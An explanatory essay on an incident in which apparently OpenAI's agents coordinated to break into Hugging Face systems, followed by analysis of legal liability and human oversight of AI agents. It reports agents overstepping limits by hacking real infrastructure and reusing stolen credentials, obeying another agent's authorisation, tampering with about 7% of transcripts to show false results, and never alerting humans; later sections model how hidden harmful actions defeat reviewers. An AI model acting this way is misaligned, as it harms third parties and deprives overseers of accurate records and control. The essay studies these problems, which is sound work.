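The agents that declined are the best evidence that recognising a prohibition can guide an agent's actions. OpenAI quotes one that saw others gaining control of Hugging Face's machines and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Wijk and colleagues describe another that judged some uploads malicious and decided to stay away. The agent with the key to the cloud machines is a mixed case. As far as the investigators know, it never restarted or deleted anything, but it kept using the stolen Hugging Face credentials.

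Such restraint was rare. A more typical agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If that text reflects why the agent continued, it recognised the prohibition but gave it too little weight.

The investigators also had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It labeled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 as having an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. The investigators did not check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, the agents acted for reasons, but the prohibition had little influence on what they did.

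OpenAI describes one agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. OpenAI says the agent forgot its initial qualms, but it might have remembered them and thought the message resolved them. If so, the prohibition did guide the agent, and its mistake was to think that another agent could lift it.

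A developer has to teach an agent that disregards prohibitions to give them more weight, but has to teach an agent that obeys the wrong authority who can give permission. OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. The company had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, which may explain why a stranger's message influenced it so strongly, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

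After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks. The company found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the system prompt (standing instructions) and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. This is only a rough test of whether changing the model's permissions changes its behaviour, because OpenAI changed the software as well as the instructions. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary in its technical report on the incident. If the instructions caused most of the drop, the model can follow a limit that is stated clearly enough. The agents in July had only short, generic system prompts.

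Nobody tested whether the agents were conscious. One agent responded to the discovery of the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and another did what it called an "emotional check" before agreeing to end its own run to help the others. These phrases are not good evidence of feeling, and neither are the apologies from agents that deleted databases.

### How far to trust the records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. They had good coverage of the message board, and could attribute 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents responsible.

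The transcripts are less certain evidence of what the agents understood, partly because a chain of thought can omit what actually drove a model. Agents had also tampered with at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so that the record showed a false result or a command that the agent had not run. The investigators found only small, obvious tampering, but they could have missed subtler cases. A search found no agents planning to falsify their reasoning, as opposed to the record of their actions. One agent wondered whether anyone was recording its thoughts.

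Wijk and colleagues agreed that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. They say they note every redaction that was important to their conclusions. But OpenAI also limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase the rest. The exact words matter here because they may show whether an agent meant that an action would not score or that it was not allowed.

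The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

A more serious problem is that the three investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, because there was far too much for them to read. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. If so, the summaries probably overstate the agents' ethical hesitation. The investigators also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. Verbatim quotations are safer than summaries, but Sol selected many of them.

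### Whether the agents were only instruments

A commentator in Social Europe argues that the refusals mean little. The commentator defines a full agent as something that can originate its own goals, and tests for this by asking whether it can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. OpenAI's agents fail this test, the commentator argues, because they pursued absurd tasks to the end, when real agents would have questioned the tasks or escaped to be free. A person who obeys an unethical order has to overcome something, such as their own judgment or discomfort, but the commentator says these systems had nothing to overcome. Some agents did decline, but the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which to the commentator suggests "just statistical variation" rather than a principled position.

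The commentator is right that the behaviour varied, and with hundreds of agents one would expect a few to do something unusual. But variation alone doesn't show that the refusals were random, because copies of the same model had read different messages and arrived at different stages of the attack. If a nurse reports one colleague's mistake and overlooks another's, we would want to know how the two cases differed before deciding that she has no principles.

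To test whether a refusing agent acted for a reason, investigators would need to restart it many times from just before it refused, say 100 times with its original records and 100 times with records showing that Hugging Face had agreed to the test. If it refused in 95 of the original runs but joined the attack in most of the others, its refusal would have depended on the lack of permission. If it refused in eight runs out of 100 with either set of records, "statistical variation" would be a fair description. The investigators could not have done this with the research model because they had no access to it. The refusals are consistent with reason-guided action but don't establish it.

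Some agents ended or endangered their own runs to get information for others, so the claim that they cared only about their assigned goals fits the records less well. One of these agents still had a very large budget for its task and hesitated until the others persuaded it. OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing whatever might be useful to the collective, which nobody had asked them to do.

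The commentator anticipates part of this, and replies that OpenAI had trained the models to coordinate and help each other. That training may well explain the behaviour, but if so, it gave the models aims that could conflict with the assigned task, and the agent that hesitated did have something to overcome. The commentator could insist that aims acquired in training are not the agent's own, which returns to the general dispute over goals set from outside.

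Even if the commentator is right about agency, the agents could still have had predictive understanding. The commentator blames the attack on their "mistaken assumption" about the scorer, which makes sense only if the way they represented the test guided what they did. The essay's main point is that the people who build and run such systems should take responsibility for them. Who is legally liable for the attack is a separate question, which can be answered without agreement about what agency is.

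### What the overseers missed

People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert from a monitoring tool found that agents were using a shared service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents' activity took that service down, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The leaders handling the problem did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

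In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone report that the agents carried out much of the break-in within 13 hours. OpenAI took more than a week to find out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, after a separate alert about its own systems.

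OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' chains of thought during these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be optimistic, since the company improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. An alert also might not have prevented the breach, since staff received an alert in June and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

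When Wijk and colleagues had Sol search all the transcripts, they found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six in which one considered it. One agent noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task. Another recognised a "massive real HF security breach artifact" and wondered whether to notify someone, but concluded that there was no user to tell and did not look for another way to report it. The agents that refused to continue did not tell any human why, so their refusals did little to help overseers.

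Some of the agents recognised that an action needed permission, asked for it, and waited for the answer. But they posted their requests on the message board, where only other agents could reply. This is a problem for any company that expects an agent to speak up when something is wrong.

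## Assigning fault when an AI agent causes harm

A prosecutor could not charge any of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, even if they all knew they had no permission, because software is not a legal person. OpenAI and its employees could face charges, but nobody has produced evidence that a human there wanted the break-in or asked for it. Many offences require intent, knowledge or recklessness, and when an agent causes harm, the only possible defendants may be people who never meant it to happen.

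Lawyers disagree about how to assign fault when an AI agent causes harm. Some would judge the people behind the agent by how careful they were. Others would also let the agent's apparent intentions count against the company that used it.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally blame someone for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control its behaviour, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its maker could not have predicted. Matthias concluded that it might then be unfair to hold anyone responsible, and that society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

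In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not predict what the weapon would choose, or the commander, who could not control it. He also thought nobody could hold the weapon responsible, because it could not suffer and so could not be punished. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

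Matthias's argument concerns how well people understand the machine, so it applies even if the machine understands nothing. Sparrow excuses the weapon because it has no experiences. If it felt nothing, his responsibility gap would remain even if the weapon predicted the deaths and recognised that they were forbidden.

One reply is that people can be responsible for using something unpredictable. If a woman lets a dog that bites run loose in a park, she can't predict whom it will bite, but she is still at fault. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, makes a similar comparison in the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). He says a tiger's owner may not have intended what the tiger did but is still responsible for leaving its cage unlocked.

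That reply only partly closes the gap. The dog's owner is to blame for letting it loose, which is less serious than deliberately injuring someone. If an agent did something that would be murder if a person did it, convicting its operator of carelessness might seem too lenient, but convicting her of murder would be unjust.

### Holding people to a standard of care

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the view that today's AI agents lack human-like intentions, which is a version of the premise that AI systems do not understand their actions. They worry that people could use AI to avoid liability that depends on intention. So they would hold the people who design, train and use these systems to objective standards, which compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done. Where necessary, they would also have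 courts presume that a program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to maintain its records. The agent deletes a file of allergies to clear an error, a doctor then prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient, and the patient's injuries cost her $200,000. A software lock on deletions would have prevented this.

To win a negligence claim against the clinic, the patient must show that it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If the chance of such an injury was 1 in 50 each year, the expected loss was $4,000 a year. A clinic that refused to spend $2,000 a year on a lock would look careless. If the lock cost $10,000 a year, leaving it out might be reasonable, and the patient could recover nothing.

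Under strict liability, the clinic would have to compensate her in both cases if the deletion caused her injury. It would still have no financial reason to buy the $10,000 lock. But it would have to add the expected $4,000 a year to the cost of using the agent, and might decide that the agent wasn't worth it. Ayres and Balkin want companies to bear the costs of the risks they create, including the risks of choosing to use AI at all.

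The patient could also compare the agent with a human clerk. Employers are generally liable for a clerk's careless mistakes at work, even if they hired and supervised the clerk well. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should be able to reduce their duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one. On that principle, the clinic would be liable if a reasonable clerk would not have deleted the file, however careful the clinic itself had been.

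A claim against the agent's developer may be less strict than it sounds. American courts generally decide whether a product's design is defective by weighing the design's risks against its benefits, and Ayres and Balkin think this test is the best analogy for judging a badly designed or trained AI system. In practice, applying the test can be much like asking whether the designer took reasonable care.

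None of these claims requires finding out what the agent understood. Evidence that it knew what the file was for might change the estimated risk, but the clinic's duty would be the same.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind largely to protect their liberty. For example, a journalist who could be sued for any honest mistake about a politician might stop writing about politicians. Ayres and Balkin think a program has no such liberty to protect. That argument would still hold if agents were found to predict and recognise harm, and would weaken only if agents had a freedom worth protecting. So most of their proposal doesn't depend on the premise they start from.

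A stronger objection concerns the humans, whom Ayres and Balkin would hold liable for a mere failure of reasonable care, even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human who acted directly. More companies would pay damages in civil cases, but in a criminal case an engineer could go to prison for a careless mistake, and fear of that might discourage useful work. The objection is weaker for the two applications they develop, defamation and copyright, which are mostly civil matters.

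### Treating an agent's conduct as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay argue that courts can treat what an agent does as intentional without deciding whether it has a mind. Courts already do something similar with people and companies. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes by attributing employees' knowledge to the company, although it has no mind of its own.

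Gervais and Nay separate three questions that people often confuse. Status is whether an AI system is a legal person with rights and duties. Attribution is how the law assigns intent and responsibility for what the system does. Governance is how to manage risk and compensate victims, such as through regulation and insurance.

Suppose a company's purchasing agent tells a supplier that its budget is $40,000 when it is really $60,000. The supplier can't sue the agent, because the agent has no legal status. But a court could attribute the false statement to the company, and a legislature could require the company to insure against such losses. When Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations between AI agents, the agents similarly invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

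They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional:

1. Autonomy: whether it chooses its own steps without real-time human control.
2. Persistence: whether it adapts to obstacles and continues towards its goal.
3. Reliance: whether its design leads people to trust it.
4. Opacity: whether even its designers struggle to explain its behaviour.
5. Context: whether people use it somewhere risky, such as in healthcare or with children.

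One test of persistence involved interfering with an agent 50 times while it tried to build server software. The agent often changed its methods, and sometimes gave up, but never switched to a different goal. This is some evidence that the goal guided its actions, though it doesn't show that the agent could recognise a prohibition. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments with little human steering and made the preliminary evaluation, so an independent replication would be useful.

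Only autonomy and persistence clearly provide evidence of the agent's purposes. An agent does not become more purposeful when a hospital buys it, or when its designers no longer understand how it works. Gervais and Nay can accept this, because they use "intentional" for conduct that the law has good reason to treat in a certain way. But the word could mislead a jury into thinking the agent had meant to hurt someone. It might be clearer to hold hospitals to a higher standard of care and to require companies to explain how their systems work.

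The two proposals are more similar than they appear. Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of the view that AI systems cannot have intentions and that responsibility must always lead back to a human. But Ayres and Balkin would presume intentions where the law needs them, and Gervais and Nay also want humans to pay. The proposals differ more over whether an agent's own behaviour can supply the intention that a legal claim requires.

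### What courts and legislatures have done

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In 2017, a fault at Quoine disrupted the supply of prices, and B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set for such situations. It sold one currency for about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

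No human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades. They asked whether he knew that anyone who accepted such a price would be making a mistake, and meant to take advantage of it. They found that he did not, so the contracts were valid. Lord Mance dissented, and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

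The majority's approach suited programs that did only what their programmers had told them. It fits language models badly, because nobody writes their responses in advance. Knowing what the engineers were thinking during training would not show why the clinic's agent deleted the allergy file. The judge who first heard the case had left open what courts should do with a computer that could be said to have a mind of its own. Lord Mance's test would be easier to apply to such a system, since it doesn't require finding a programmer who anticipated the situation.

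California's legislators were more concerned about companies blaming their software. Under AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026, civil defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion article arguing that executives should face prosecution, notes that the law doesn't automatically make a company liable. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

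AB 316 should stop a company from defending itself simply by saying that its agent acted on its own. Under these exceptions, though, the clinic could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, which is often what people mean when they call an agent autonomous. A company whose agent does something truly surprising may therefore still win.

Other states have addressed AI's legal status. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In June, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* describes the Idaho and Utah laws as preventing government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, which is narrower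 than claiming that AI has no experiences.

Ohio's H.B. 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. They could not marry, own property, lead a business or bear liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The bill explicitly states the premise that AI systems lack understanding, but only in the sense of conscious understanding.

The rules on liability do not need a declaration that AI systems are not sentient. Sentience does not determine legal personhood, which companies have and animals that feel pain do not. If Ohio's legislators discovered that an AI system was sentient, they would still have good reason to stop a company from transferring its debts to a system with no money. The discovery would matter more for what people owe the system. The Regulatory Review objects that such laws permanently settle the question of sentience while research continues.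 A later legislature could repeal them, though probably not quickly.

Denying AI systems personhood also leaves some ways to avoid debts. Gervais and Nay note that, under the law of several American states, AI systems can already operate limited liability companies without continuous human oversight. The company is then the legal person, and it might have almost no money when someone sues. Ohio's ban on AI systems leading businesses would address this problem more directly than its statement about sentience.

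### Entering a system without permission

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. This causes trouble when only the machine seems to have intended it, although the law does not thereby assume that a machine could not have.

The statute contains several offences, and the required mental state can differ between the access and the damage.

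| Offence | What the defendant must have had in mind about the entry | What the defendant must have had in mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intended the access | No damage required |
| Sending harmful code | Knowingly sent the code | Intended the damage |
| Recklessly causing damage | Intended the access | Was reckless about the damage |
| Causing damage and loss | Intended the access | Nothing further required |

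The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris*. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites. He argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. In 1991, a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the law at the time required them to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

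*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites the Morris case in support of liability for companies whose agents break into other systems. The case helps to show that losing control of a program does not excuse the damage it causes. But Morris designed his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, so the case does not show that a company intends a break-in when its agent chooses one unprompted.

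Cohen and colleagues also argue that a company might be guilty of recklessly causing damage if it disabled a powerful agent's safeguards while leaving it connected to the outside world. This plausibly describes recklessness, but the offence also requires intentional access without authorisation, and they don't explain which human intended that access.

To convict a person at OpenAI of one of the access offences, a prosecutor would have to prove several things about that person:

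1. They accessed Hugging Face's computers. Starting an agent might count as access, though no court has ruled on a case like this.
2. They intended that access. Being able to foresee it would not be enough.
3. They knew the facts that made it unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes Justice Department guidance that requires prosecutors to be ready to prove this.
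4. They were reckless about the damage, if the charge requires it.

People at OpenAI told the agents to break into software, but that access was authorised because the targets were in OpenAI's own test. On the public evidence, nobody intended the agents to access Hugging Face. The prosecutor would find it easier to show that staff were aware of some risk, because they had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May.

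Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) explains how the user's instructions could affect a case. If a manager tells an agent to hack a competitor, the agent is her tool and her intent is enough. If she asks it to "find out what they charge", knowing that it is good at hacking, a court would have to decide whether her choice to use it amounted to knowing participation. If she meant the agent to look for flaws in one network and it unexpectedly broke into another, criminal intent would be hard to prove unless she had ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

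Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if the person believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts might infer awareness when a company declines to test an opaque system in a high-risk setting. That seems right if the managers suspected what the test would show, but a company that never thought of testing may only have been negligent. Wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and it is less clear that it could substitute for the intention to access a computer.

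Lawyers disagree about how far past incidents would change this. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that only the first company whose agents carried out such a break-in could say it didn't know. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar break-ins. But a company can know that agents sometimes hack without being practically certain that they will do so on the next run. Repeated incidents make recklessness easier to prove, but they would prove knowledge only if break-ins became close to routine.

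Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on this statute in its current form for such cases. But Michael Zweiback, another former prosecutor, told the Los Angeles Times that the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that he would pursue people who create models to commit crimes, which would exclude companies whose tests went wrong.

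Victims can also sue under the statute, but only for losses caused by a violation, so they must prove the same mental states. A negligence claim would not require that proof. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that the company would not take legal action for the time being.

Courts have begun to hear civil claims about agents under the hacking statute. Amazon sued Perplexity because its AI browser entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but after Amazon had revoked permission. A judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some claims and ordered an injunction, which was on hold during an appeal in July 2026. Alston & Bird notes that the judge focused on the revoked permission rather than on whether a human directed each visit. Perplexity had been told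 to stop, so its case is very different from one where nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing.

In autumn 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed changing the statute. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers could face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the bill's introduction on 1 October.

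The rule for developers resembles the standard of care that Ayres and Balkin propose, and it raises the same concern about criminal punishment for carelessness. In MeriTalk's summary, the rule for operators describes the agent as reckless. A court would then have to decide whether the agent must have been aware of the risk, or whether it is enough that a person acting the same way would have been reckless.

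### Whether machine intent would let companies escape blame

A company might welcome a finding that its AI agent acted intentionally. Employers are usually liable for what employees do as part of their work, but often not when an employee is pursuing purposes entirely of her own. An employer probably has to pay if its delivery driver hits a pedestrian on her round, but probably not if she takes the van to rob a bank. A company could similarly argue that its AI agent was pursuing its own purposes, which would be hard to argue if the law treated the agent as a tool.

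The argument would fail in many cases, because agents often break rules to finish the work they were given. The clinic's agent deleted the file to clear an error that the clinic wanted cleared. Gervais and Nay suggest that when an agent's instructions are broad, everything it does to carry them out could count as part of its job. A company would have a better argument if its agent abandoned its task to help other agents, but the company would still have to explain why it should not be held responsible for tendencies it had trained into the agent.

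Attributing an agent's apparent knowledge to a company can also increase what the company owes. In American copyright law, a court can generally award up to $30,000 for each work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Suppose an agent copies 100 photographs after noting that their licences forbid it, and nobody at the company knows. Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model cannot infringe wilfully because it has no intentions. On that view, the company would owe at most $3 million unless a human had acted wilfully. If a court attributed the agent's apparent knowledge to the company, the maximum would rise to $15 million. In this case, the premise that machines don't understand their actions protects the company.

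The effect on criminal law could be even greater. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". American courts can convict a company for a crime that an employee commits at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If courts extended that rule to AI agents, what the agents wrote about lacking permission could establish the intent that is missing from the case against the humans.

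Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "pretty hard" to attribute an agent's intent to the companies. Gervais and Nay do not propose doing so either. They argue that criminal punishment requires someone who can meaningfully be blamed, and they would prosecute humans for recklessly deploying dangerous systems. A defender of attribution could answer that the company would bear the punishment, and that companies can already be convicted of crimes their managers had forbidden. But in those cases, at least one human chose to commit the crime.

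Attributing the agent's knowledge to the company would also not be enough to imprison an executive, which Murphy says he wants to be possible. The executive could still truthfully say that she knew nothing. A prosecutor would have a much better case if the executive had read a report of three earlier break-ins and approved the next test without changing anything. Her decision would be just as reckless whether or not the agents understood what they were doing.

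## How oversight rules would change if the system understands

Courts assign fault after an agent has caused harm, whereas lawmakers and companies write oversight rules to prevent harm. If they became convinced that AI agents can predict an action's effects, recognise that the action is forbidden, and hold back for that reason, they might leave the rules alone, relax them, tighten them, or give the agents duties of their own.

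### Four responses

A legislator who wants to keep the current rules can argue that regulators don't need to know whether an AI system understands its actions to regulate its risk. If understanding makes a system safer, the system will cause fewer accidents, and regulators can respond to the accident figures without knowing what explains them. Article 14(3) of the AI Act already allows for this by scaling oversight to the risk.

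Judging a machine by its record under supervision works well if the machine, like a boiler, behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. An agent that recognises inspections might behave better during them, and its record would then be a poor guide to what it does alone. The regulator can avoid deciding whether the agent has a mind, but still has to find out how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

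One argument for relaxing the rules is that overseers have limited attention. If an agent can tell which of its actions are doubtful, a person can concentrate on those and skip thousands of routine ones. Human intervention can also make things worse. Laux (2023) notes in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that some aircraft manufacturers let the automated flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot override the system. When the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere where this would increase the risks or harm performance. The enacted Article 14(4) has no such exception. To justify lighter supervision, though, an agent must report its mistakes as well as recognise them.

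People who would tighten the rules expect that an agent that understands its actions will sometimes be dishonest about them. California, New York and the drafters of the European code already provide for models that deceive their developers. Adding reviewers achieves little if the agent has kept the harmful action out of everything they read, so stricter oversight would have to give them evidence that the agent does not control, such as logs from a separate system. It would also rely more on software locks.

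Lawmakers could require agents that can recognise forbidden actions to refuse and report them. A bank expects this of a clerk who notices signs of money laundering, but not of a cash machine, which cannot notice them. Such a duty would prevent harm only if the agent acts on what it recognises, and some models judge an action wrong and take it anyway.

A company can combine these responses, because an agent may not treat all kinds of harm the same way. The agent might readily report an arithmetic mistake but hide a shortcut that helped it finish a task. The company could then spend less time checking the agent's arithmetic and more time checking how it got past obstacles.

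### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The choice between these responses depends partly on how much protection human overseers provide now. In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. They rely too much on algorithms in some cases and too little in others, and they are bad at judging when a prediction is accurate. Green feared that the policies could therefore make a flawed system look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works before they use an algorithm.

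Laux adds that the evidence on these biases is still disputed, but some recent experiments have found large effects. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%.

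Warning people about the problem may not be enough. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with optional help from ChatGPT. All had received 20 hours of training in using AI, which included checking its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

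Neither experiment involved watching an agent at work, and in both the advice was wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. An overseer who sees one error in a thousand actions has less reason to distrust the system and may be even less alert when the error occurs. If so, an agent that understood its work well would make its overseer less effective because it was right so often.

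Laux proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. His six principles are drawn from the ways democracies limit the people who govern them: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency. In a company, a reviewer might have to give a reason for approving an unusual action, hold the job for a fixed period, and share the most serious decisions with somebody else. He developed the principles mainly for public bodies but thinks they can be relevant to private ones.

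He also points to evidence that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. If that human catches very few errors, the trust is misplaced and may leave people worse off.

### What flagging and hiding do to the numbers

Much depends on whether an agent reports what it recognises. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 200 of them harmful, and a human reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones in time to stop them but misses the other 80.

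Now suppose the agent recognises 80% of its harmful actions and flags them before they take effect. The company stops all 160. The reviewer catches 60% of the other 40, which is 24, so 16 get through.

Finally, suppose the agent hides 100 of the harmful actions, for example by leaving them out of its reports. The reviewer catches only 20% of these, so 80 get through. The agent still flags 80% of the other 100, and the reviewer catches 60% of the 20 it doesn't flag, so another eight get through, for a total of 88.

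| What the agent does | Harmful actions that get through with the reviewer | Without the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing, hides nothing | 80 | 200 |
| Flags 80%, hides nothing | 16 | 40 |
| Hides 100, flags 80% of the rest | 88 | 120 |

The right-hand column contains the best argument for relaxing the rules. If the agent flags honestly, the company could dismiss the reviewer and let through half as many harmful actions as when she worked without flags. But if the agent hides 100 harmful actions, 120 get through without her, and the agent's 80 correct flags would make it look honest.

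If the agent hides *h* of the 200 harmful actions, the number that get through with a reviewer is 0.8*h* + 0.08(200 − *h*), or 16 + 0.72*h*. This reaches 80, the number that got through before the agent flagged anything, when *h* is about 89. Without a reviewer, the number is 40 + 0.8*h*, which reaches 80 when *h* is 50. A company that wants to drop its reviewer therefore needs better evidence that the agent isn't hiding harmful actions than a company that keeps her.

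These results depend on several assumptions:

- The company stops every flagged action. If a person checks the flags and wrongly clears a tenth of the harmful ones, another 16 get through and the honest agent's total doubles to 32.
- The reviewer is as alert as before. If the flags make her complacent and she catches only 20% of what the agent doesn't flag, the honest agent's total is again 32.
- The agent and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both might miss the same difficult cases.
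- False alarms cost nothing. If the agent also flags 5% of the 9,800 harmless actions, someone has to deal with 490 of them.
- All the harmful actions are equally bad. Sixteen deleted databases would be much worse than 80 misspelt invoices.

The company cannot learn *h* from the agent's own reports. It could have a separate team thoroughly investigate 1,000 randomly chosen actions that the agent did not flag, using records the agent cannot alter. The team should find about four harmful actions if the agent is honest and about twelve if it is hiding 100. Chance could obscure a difference of that size, so the company would want to repeat the exercise. The team also has to be much better than the reviewer at finding what the agent hid. Laux distinguishes overseers who can change a decision as it is made from those who review decisions afterwards, for instance by checking system logs. An honest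 agent makes the first kind of overseer's job easier, but the company learns whether the agent is honest from the second kind.

The company could also cause the problem. If it stops every action the agent flags and trains the agent to finish tasks, the agent may learn that flagging keeps it from finishing them.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues make a detailed proposal for giving agents duties. An agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law, so it should refuse illegal orders and not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that serves its user. Suppose a tax inspector has asked the invoicing company for its records, and the manager wants them deleted. A henchman would delete them if it expected nobody to find out, whereas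 a law-following agent would refuse even if it were certain the deletion would go unnoticed.

Both agents may predict the same consequences and recognise the same prohibition, so they differ in whether reasons guide their actions. The proposal does not require conscious understanding. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers can design an agent to act like someone who accepts the law as binding, whatever mental state it has, if any.

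AI agents currently have no legal duties. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI systems to obey the law with telling cows to, because the law imposes duties on persons and agents are not persons. He and his co-authors would make agents "legal actors", which have duties but need not have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the other direction, since young children have rights but fewer duties than adults. The co-authors also argue that being a tool need not rule out having duties. If a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to.

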